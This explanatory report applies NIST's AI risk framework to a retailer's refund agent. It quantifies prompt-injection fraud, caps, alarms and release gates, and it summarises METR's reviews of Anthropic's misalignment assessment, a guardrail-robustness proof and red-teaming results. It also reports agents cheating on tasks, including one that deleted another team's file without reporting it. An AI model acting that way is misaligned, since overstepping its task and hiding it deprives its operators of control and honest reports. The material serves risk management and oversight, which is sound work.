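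The team therefore considers a cap on automatic refunds, with staff reviewing anything larger. It assumes that fraudsters who get past the agent always take the full amount the cap allows, and that reviewers stop every forbidden refund above it. For the success rate it uses 11.6%, the upper end of the test interval. With a 10% yearly chance of a campaign of 600 refunds, the expected loss is

cap × (1,200 × 11.6% + 10% × 600) = cap × 199.2.

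Without a cap, the average refund of $400 takes its place in the formula.

| Cap on automatic refunds | Expected fraud loss a year | Loss from one campaign | Yearly cost of staff review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $79,680 | $240,000 | $0 |
| $250 | $49,800 | $150,000 | $28,800 |
| $200 | $39,840 | $120,000 | $48,000 |
| $100 | $19,920 | $60,000 | $144,000 |

The $200 cap is the highest of these that meets both limits. A $100 cap would reduce expected fraud by another $19,920 but cost $96,000 more in staff time. The retailer had agreed to keep reducing risk where the cost was proportionate, but it can reasonably decline to spend almost five dollars to save one.

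The test changed the decision. At the earlier 5% success rate, a $250 cap would have led to an expected loss of

$250 × (1,200 × 5% + 60) = $30,000,

comfortably within the limit. The retailer would have released the agent with a cap that looks too loose in light of the test.

The choice of 11.6% also matters because, at the updated best estimate of 7.8%, the $250 cap would lead to a loss of about $38,400 and would pass. Using 7.8% would be defensible, since the $40,000 limit applies to an average. The team prefers the upper end because real fraudsters will favour the attacks that work best, while the test gave all ten scenarios equal weight. It also wants to avoid approving a cap that a slightly larger test would show to be inadequate. The team should record this choice in the register as a deliberate safety margin.

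Fraud losses and review costs together come to $78,600 a year with the $250 cap and $87,840 with the $200 cap. If the retailer cared only about total cost, it would choose $250. It pays the extra $9,240 a year for a margin that keeps it within its limit at the cautious success rate.

The alarm and the cap depend on each other. If the alarm failed and a campaign lasted 48 hours, even a $100 cap would allow

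2,400 × $100 = $240,000

in losses, more than the campaign limit. The retailer could add a daily cap on the agent's total refunds, which would limit a campaign even if nobody noticed it. The drawback is that a fraudster could use up the day's allowance and leave honest customers waiting for staff.

The cap also has to apply to the total refunded on a purchase, not just to each payment, or a fraudster could split a $400 refund into two of $200. Honest customers may try to split refunds too if large ones take days to approve. NIST notes that a response to one risk can create another, in this case delays for customers with expensive orders. The retailer should count these delays alongside the money it saves.

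Finally, the retailer could meet the limit and still lack the money for a bad year. One campaign under the $200 cap would cost $120,000, three times the expected annual loss. NIST suggests setting aside a "risk reserve" of money or staff time for such an event. The retailer could hold the $120,000 as a reserve or buy insurance for part of it, although insurance wouldn't restore customers' trust.

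### How much weight the $200 cap can bear

The $200 cap meets the expected-loss limit by only

$40,000 − $39,840 = $160 a year.

Very small errors in the other estimates would remove this margin. Seven more injection attempts a year would be enough. An alarm ten minutes slower than planned would also be enough, because each extra hour of a campaign adds $1,000 to the expected annual loss.

The larger problem is the test itself. The 11.6% figure assumes that all 300 attempts were independent, but each scenario accounted for 30 of them. With the modest correlation that the team considered earlier, the upper end of the interval rises to about 16%. The expected loss under the $200 cap would then be

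$200 × (1,200 × 16% + 60) = $50,400,

which fails. A $100 cap would still pass, at $25,200.

The retailer should therefore treat $200 as a provisional cap. Testing more kinds of attack could resolve much of the uncertainty. If 1,200 independent attempts again gave an 8% success rate, the upper end would fall to about 9.7% and the expected loss to about $35,300, leaving a margin of nearly $5,000. If the success rate were higher, the retailer would need a lower cap or a better agent.

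The other assumptions also need evidence. A drill can test whether staff stop a campaign within 12 hours, and placing fake refund requests in the review queue can test whether reviewers catch fraud above the cap. Reviewers matter most for the largest refunds, because if they approve one in ten fraudulent requests for $2,000, a fraudster gains as much per request on average as from an automatic $200 refund.

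The 10% chance of a campaign will remain a judgement. The team made that judgement before learning that attacks succeed more often than it had thought, so it should ask its experts to reconsider the figure. Under the $200 cap, each percentage point added to the chance of a campaign adds $1,200 to the expected loss. The register should list these assumptions next to the cap, with a date for reviewing them. Otherwise, a future manager may see "$200, within tolerance" and think the number is much better supported than it is.

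### Release gates

A release gate is a point in a project that a system can't pass until someone has checked it against written conditions. Under Manage 1.1 in NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, an organisation determines whether the system achieves its purpose and whether development or deployment should proceed. NIST doesn't specify the conditions, but the retailer can take most of them from its limits.

The retailer can use the approach of Campos and colleagues, who match each level of measured risk with a required level of control. For the refund agent, the risk measure could be the upper end of the measured success rate, and the control is the size of the cap.

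| Upper end of the success rate | Loosest of the three caps that meets the limit |
|---|---|
| Up to 8.3% | $250 |
| Above 8.3% and up to 11.6% | $200 |
| Above 11.6% and up to 28.3% | $100 |
| Above 28.3% | None, so the agent can't issue refunds |

The team can write this table before it runs the next test, which leaves less room for argument over the result. Campos and colleagues recommend the same preparation for frontier AI. Developers can set the tolerance, build the risk model and choose the thresholds before training ends, then measure the finished model and let red teamers look for dangers the plan missed. Campos and colleagues say frontier developers have few effective safeguards against the worst risks, so they mostly have to control risk through the model's capabilities. The retailer, by contrast, can't easily change its supplier's model but can change the cap in minutes.

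The table assumes 1,200 attempts a year, a 10% chance of a campaign and a working 12-hour alarm. The gate should therefore include other conditions:

- In a drill, staff stopped an invented campaign within 12 hours.
- No test gave the agent access to another customer's payment data.
- The payment system rejects a second refund for the same purchase.
- The agent grants enough of the refunds that honest customers are due.

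NIST's Measure 1.3 calls for assessment by independent assessors or by internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system. Someone outside the project should therefore check the evidence before the responsible executive decides. Touzet and colleagues sketch a stricter process for advanced AI, in which independent experts audit the developer's risk model and a regulator compares the results with limits set in advance. This would make sense where the public bears the risk. The retailer mostly risks its own money on refunds, so an internal gate is adequate for that part of the decision.

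The executive needs more choices than yes or no. One is a limited release, in which the agent handles 10% of conversations under the $200 cap. The retailer would then expect 120 scattered attempts a year. Even at a 16% success rate, the expected loss would be

120 × 16% × $200 + $12,000 = $15,840 a year.

About three-quarters of this comes from campaigns, because a group needs access to only one agent to start a campaign. A limited release therefore does little to reduce the largest loss, and the alarm must work from the first day. The limited release still keeps the expected loss well within the limit while the team tests more attacks. But with only about ten attempts a month, measuring the success rate from real use would be slow.

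### Deciding to stop development

A gate before release is enough only if the system cannot cause harm until customers use it. The models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents reached outside organisations during testing, so a gate at the end of the project would have come too late. A team whose tests could affect outsiders also needs a gate before testing.

The retailer should decide in advance which results would end the project or remove the refund function. Suppose a larger test put the upper end of the success rate at 30%. With a $100 cap, the expected loss would be

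$100 × (1,200 × 30% + 60) = $42,000,

and none of the three caps would meet the limit. The retailer could try a still lower cap, but staff would then review most refunds and the agent would save little work.

In Manage 2.1, NIST asks organisations to consider practical alternatives that don't use AI. An ordinary web form could approve simple refunds by checking order records, while the agent answered questions. A fraudster couldn't get around the form's rules with a cleverly worded message. Even if the agent passes its tests, the retailer should compare the cost of this design with the $48,000 a year it plans to spend on reviewing refunds. The money it has already spent on the agent shouldn't affect the comparison.

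A breach of the payment data ban would be a reason to stop the refund agent immediately, whatever the expected loss. NIST says that when risk is unacceptable, development and deployment should cease "in a safe manner". Staff would first withdraw the agent's access to payments and customer records, then take over open conversations and keep the logs. The OCC similarly counts continuing critical business processes as part of resilience for banks. The retailer therefore needs enough trained staff to process refunds without the agent. Otherwise, managers will be under pressure to keep a faulty agent running.

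The retailer also needs a rule for restarting the agent after it has been stopped. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work after an incident. The retailer should require the team to find the cause, fix it, and repeat the failed test and all the other injection tests, since the fix may have opened another route for attack. The executive responsible for release, not the engineer who made the fix, should then decide whether to restore the agent's access.

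## Monitoring the limits and checking the assessment

The $200 refund cap keeps losses within the retailer's limits only if several assumptions hold, and any of them could become false after release. For each assumption, the team should decide what to measure, what value triggers action, and what to do first.

| Assumption behind the cap | What to watch | Trigger | First action |
|---|---|---|---|
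| Fraudsters make 1,200 injection attempts a year | Attempts detected each month (100 expected) | 130 or more | Reopen the assessment |
| At most 11.6% of attempts succeed | Forbidden refunds that an audit finds (about 8 a month expected) | 17 in a month, or 140 in twelve months | Cut the cap to $100 |
| Staff end a campaign within 12 hours | Time taken in a quarterly drill | More than 12 hours | Cut the cap to $100 until a drill succeeds |
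| The yearly chance of a campaign is 10% | Campaigns, including those that staff stop early | One | Estimate the chance again |
| Reviewers catch fraud above the cap | Invented fraudulent refunds in their queue | One approval | Add a second reviewer |
| The payment system enforces the cap | A daily attempt to refund $201 to a test account | One payment | Stop automatic refunds |

A single campaign is enough to undermine the cap. In the earlier Bayesian example, one campaign raised the chance of another from 10% to 16.4%. Each percentage point adds $1,200 to the expected annual loss under the $200 cap, so the new total would be

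$39,840 + 6.4 × $1,200 = $47,520,

well above the $40,000 limit.

The team should agree before release on how to respond to alerts, because an alert is of little use to someone who doesn't know what to do about it. Staff can lower the cap first and investigate afterwards. *Framing the Risk Management Framework* (Winters and Fergusson, 2023) lists the steps that NIST's Playbook suggests under Measure, including setting control limits to detect anomalies, defining what happens after an alert, and continually comparing monitoring results with risk tolerances.

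The daily $201 refund is worthwhile even for such a simple rule, because guardrails can fail without anyone noticing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in the classifiers (screening programs) it uses against chemical and biological misuse. The daily refund would expose a broken cap within a day.

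### Why 130 attempts is the trigger

If attempts are independent and their average rate is steady, the monthly count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. The trigger is three standard deviations above the expected count:

100 + 3 × √100 = 130.

Chance alone would produce a count that high in only about 0.2% of months, so the likelier explanation is that something has changed.

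Real attempts may come in clusters. Suppose 25 fraudsters a month make four attempts each. The average is still 100, but if the number of fraudsters varies at random, the standard deviation is

4 × √25 = 20.

A count of 130 is now only 1.5 standard deviations above average, so the team would get nearly one false alarm a year. The team could count fraudsters instead of attempts and set the trigger at 25 + 3 × 5 = 40.

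The trigger also misses smaller changes that matter. If attempts rose to an average of 115 a month, the expected annual loss would be

$200 × (1,380 × 11.6% + 60) ≈ $44,000,

which is over the limit, yet only about one month in eleven would reach 130. A six-month total does better. Its expected value is 600 and its three-standard-deviation trigger is 674, which the higher rate would reach about three times in four. Even so, no alarm can reliably detect the seven extra attempts a year that would use up the cap's $160 margin.

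The team can count only the attempts it detects. The UK AI Security Institute faces the same difficulty when it uses a language model to look for cheating in records of its tests. It checks this monitor against examples of cheating that people have already identified, and treats its counts as lower bounds. The retailer could plant 50 invented injections a month. If the detector finds 40 of them, it is probably catching about 80% of real attempts, so the team should expect to detect 80 a month and lower the trigger to

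80 + 3 × √80 ≈ 107.

An unusually low count deserves attention too. Fraudsters might have lost interest, or they might have found wording the detector doesn't recognise.

### Problems that monitoring teams report

NIST's main publication on this work is AI 800-4. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on three workshops and 87 papers. The workshops brought together about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The researchers sorted monitoring into six categories, which the retailer can use to look for gaps:

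- **Functionality:** does the agent still grant refunds that customers are due?
- **Operations:** does the payment system confirm refunds on time?
- **Human factors:** do customers understand why the agent refused them?
- **Security:** how many injections does the agent receive, and how many succeed?
- **Compliance:** does the agent still meet data protection and payment card rules?
- **Large-scale impacts:** does the agent wrongly refuse some groups of customers more often than others?

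Almost all the triggers in the retailer's table concern security. An agent that began refusing half of all honest claims would set off none of them, so the retailer should add a trigger for wrongly refused refunds.

Experts at the workshops described a need for performance baselines and for "deviation thresholds" that prompt a review or correction. They also said it was often unclear what to monitor, or what to do after finding an anomaly. The retailer has a baseline because its team estimated each quantity before release. A company that starts measuring only after launch may treat an already poor result as normal.

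Rao and colleagues also found that the correct answers needed to judge a system's output often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available. The retailer may not learn that a refund was fraudulent until an audit weeks later, so the latest month will tend to look better than it was. The team should wait for the audit before concluding that fraud has fallen.

Logs can be another obstacle when different parts of a system keep their own. The supplier may hold the model's outputs while the retailer holds the chats and payments. Unless all three records carry the same conversation number, nobody can tell which message led to which refund. Detailed logs also contain personal information, so the retailer has to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

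AI 800-4 records what practitioners find difficult. It doesn't test which monitoring methods work best, so the retailer can use it to check for omissions but not to choose a number like 130.

### Changes that reopen the assessment

Some changes call for new work even if no trigger has gone off.

| Change | Example | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The supplier updates or replaces the model | All the attack tests and the test with honest customers, then the loss estimate |
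| New tool or permission | The agent can change delivery addresses | The system description, risk tier and threat model, then tests of the new action |
| New user group | The retailer opens the chat to business customers | The attempt rate, the refund sizes and the cost of staff review |
| New attack | Someone publishes wording that fools similar agents | A new risk scenario and test, then the success rate |

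A new model needs the most testing because its behaviour may differ greatly from the old one's. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

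The test covers 20 models, and each model's score is its average cheating rate across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Staying with one developer wouldn't remove this variation, since two of Google's newer models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, scored 8.0% and 18.6%.

These figures vary enough between models that the retailer shouldn't assume its 8% injection rate will apply to a replacement. They don't predict how often each model would grant a forbidden refund, because cheating to finish a task is a different fault from obeying a fraudster, and a model could do well on a test of one and badly on a test of the other. The retailer should keep the old model until the new one passes. If the supplier withdraws the old model first, staff should issue the refunds in the meantime.

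The retailer therefore needs its supplier to announce changes. Such coordination was also a concern at a May 2026 NIST workshop on managing AI incidents, which drew more than 400 participants. NIST published the findings in November as Internal Report 8621. Areas for future work include collecting evidence, sharing information about incidents, and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users. NIST also plans to update SP 800-61, its guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents, and to explore new resources to help model developers prepare.

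The retailer can settle some of these questions in its contract without waiting for NIST. The contract could require notice before a model change, state which logs each company keeps and for how long, and name someone at the supplier whom staff can reach during a campaign.

### What NIST's proof means for fixed defences

New attacks will keep appearing however good the retailer's filter is. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to prove that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. NIST announced the proof in June 2026.

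Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, if a mechanical procedure can list the axioms. Adding one of those statements as an axiom still leaves others unprovable. Vassilev argues that guardrails, as a finite set of rules, are limited in a similar way. A developer can add a rule to block a newly discovered prompt, but some other prompt will still get through.

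The result concerns a fixed set of guardrails facing an attacker who can adapt, and it covers every possible prompt, including ones nobody may ever find. It doesn't give the number of successful prompts, the time needed to find one, or a method of attack. A filter that stops all but one attack in a million is not universally robust, but it could still be very useful to the retailer.

Experiments are more informative about how hard such prompts are to find. In a red-teaming contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, participants broke the most resistant of 24 models in 0.3% of attempts and the least resistant in 11.4%. Even at 0.3%, someone making 1,000 independent attempts would have a

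1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, but persistence is clearly a danger even for a resistant model.

Vassilev recommends continual red teaming, regular updates to the guardrails, and preparations that limit the damage and speed up recovery when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. The retailer's cap and alarm help by cutting a campaign's maximum take from $960,000 to $120,000, which gives a group much less reason to spend months looking for the right wording.

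The cap also avoids the weakness Vassilev emphasises, that human language offers endless ways to hide harmful intent. A fraudster can persuade the agent to request $400, but the payment system enforces the cap however persuasive the fraudster is.

### How an outsider can check a cap

An outside reviewer rarely has time to repeat a whole assessment. Tracing one important number back to its evidence is a good alternative. For the $200 cap, the reviewer would start with the formula for expected loss:

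$200 × (1,200 × 11.6% + 10% × 600) = $39,840.

The register should let a reviewer trace each figure to its evidence. If the reviewer can't, that is a fault even if the figure is correct. The 11.6% is based on 24 successes in 300 attempts, which the reviewer should be able to check against the payment logs. The reviewer would also find that the interval treats all 300 attempts as independent, although they came from only ten scenarios. The 10% is based on a judgement by the retailer's experts. The figure of 600 refunds depends on a 12-hour alarm, so there should be a record of a drill.

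The reviewer can also repeat a test. The second result won't match the first exactly, so the reviewer and the team should agree beforehand on how large a difference matters. If the 300 attempts are independent and nothing has changed, a repeat should produce between about 11 and 37 successes 95% of the time. Sixty successes would suggest that the model had changed or that the record left out something important about the first test. The reviewer should also add a few new attacks, because the team may have fixed only the ten scenarios it knew about.

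Finally, the reviewer should compare the dates of the limits with the dates of the results. If the retailer raised its limit from $40,000 to $50,000 a week after a failed test, the reviewer should ask who approved the change and why. The change may be legitimate, but it is hard to assess if the company has deleted the old version. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons in its table of contents. Listing the changes lets readers compare the new thresholds with the old ones and judge the reasons.

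### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk report

The August 2026 report also shows what an outside review can do when the possible harm is much greater than refund fraud. One section argues that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developer didn't intend. It divides the argument into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that undiscovered misalignment that is both severe and widespread is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably mitigate some kinds of harm.

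In October, three researchers at METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could check the argument and evidence in the report, which is a weaker check than repeating the tests.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they concluded this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Good safeguards might still protect people from a more capable model, but that model may no longer have the limitations that kept the risk low. A large gain in capability should therefore reopen the assessment, just as a new model reopens the retailer's.

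Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also came to think, from examples Anthropic had left out of the public version, that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could agree with its conclusion without knowing about this weakness.

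Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The veto still matters because the public might never learn of a review that a company blocked.

METR had much more access, including to extensive non-public data, for two publications on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold. A developer and a reviewer can therefore agree about the risk and still be unsure whether a threshold has been crossed, which is a problem if crossing it is supposed to trigger action.

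Giving the reviewer more access didn't make more evidence public. METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The table at least tells readers what is missing, though they have to trust METR's judgement of it.

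*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that this trust is misplaced. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed the independence rules for financial auditors. Gyges also considers METR too small for the task and objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

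METR's criticism in October is some evidence that these ties don't prevent it from publishing unwelcome findings. The criticism doesn't answer the objection about authority, because METR can call a risk report inadequate but can't make Anthropic delay a model. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. This should help them find problems, but a regulator would also need the power to require a response.

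### Does using the framework reduce harm?

When NIST released the AI RMF, it left evaluating the framework's effectiveness to future work. A study could do this by comparing similar organisations before and after adoption, counting incidents the same way throughout. Counting adopters wouldn't be enough, because careful organisations may be more likely to adopt the framework.

Such a study would be hard to do. Rao and colleagues found that each incident database uses its own criteria, that reporting can depend heavily on news coverage, and that companies have little incentive to report incidents. Better monitoring could also make a company look worse. If the retailer begins auditing refunds and finds eight forbidden ones a month, its recorded incidents rise from zero to eight a month, though its losses may not have changed.

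One objection to a voluntary framework is that a company can produce the documents without changing how it builds or releases AI. The number of suggested actions makes this easier. Winters and Fergusson list more than 100 for the Measure function alone, and many involve documentation. A team could spend months on them and have no time left to test its own system by attacking it. At the NIST workshops, one participant asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring given so many compliance failures. Another complained that compliance work could delay field studies by months.

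Defenders of the framework can reply that NIST warned against treating it as a checklist. Written records also let outsiders criticise an assessment. METR, for example, could dispute Anthropic's reasoning because Anthropic had set it out in detail.

Preparing for a review can also reveal mistakes. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company was assembling material for METR when it found the test transcripts that its first search for unauthorised access had missed. This is evidence for keeping records and showing them to outsiders, but not for the AI RMF in particular, because a company can do both without it.

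Making the framework compulsory wouldn't remove the objection, because a company can fill in a required form as mechanically as a voluntary one. It is more useful to check whether the assessment changes decisions. The retailer's injection test led it to choose a $200 cap when its earlier estimate would have allowed $250. If the next year of monitoring never changes a cap, delays an update or prompts a new test, the executive should find out whether the agent has been stable or the triggers are not sensitive enough to detect changes.
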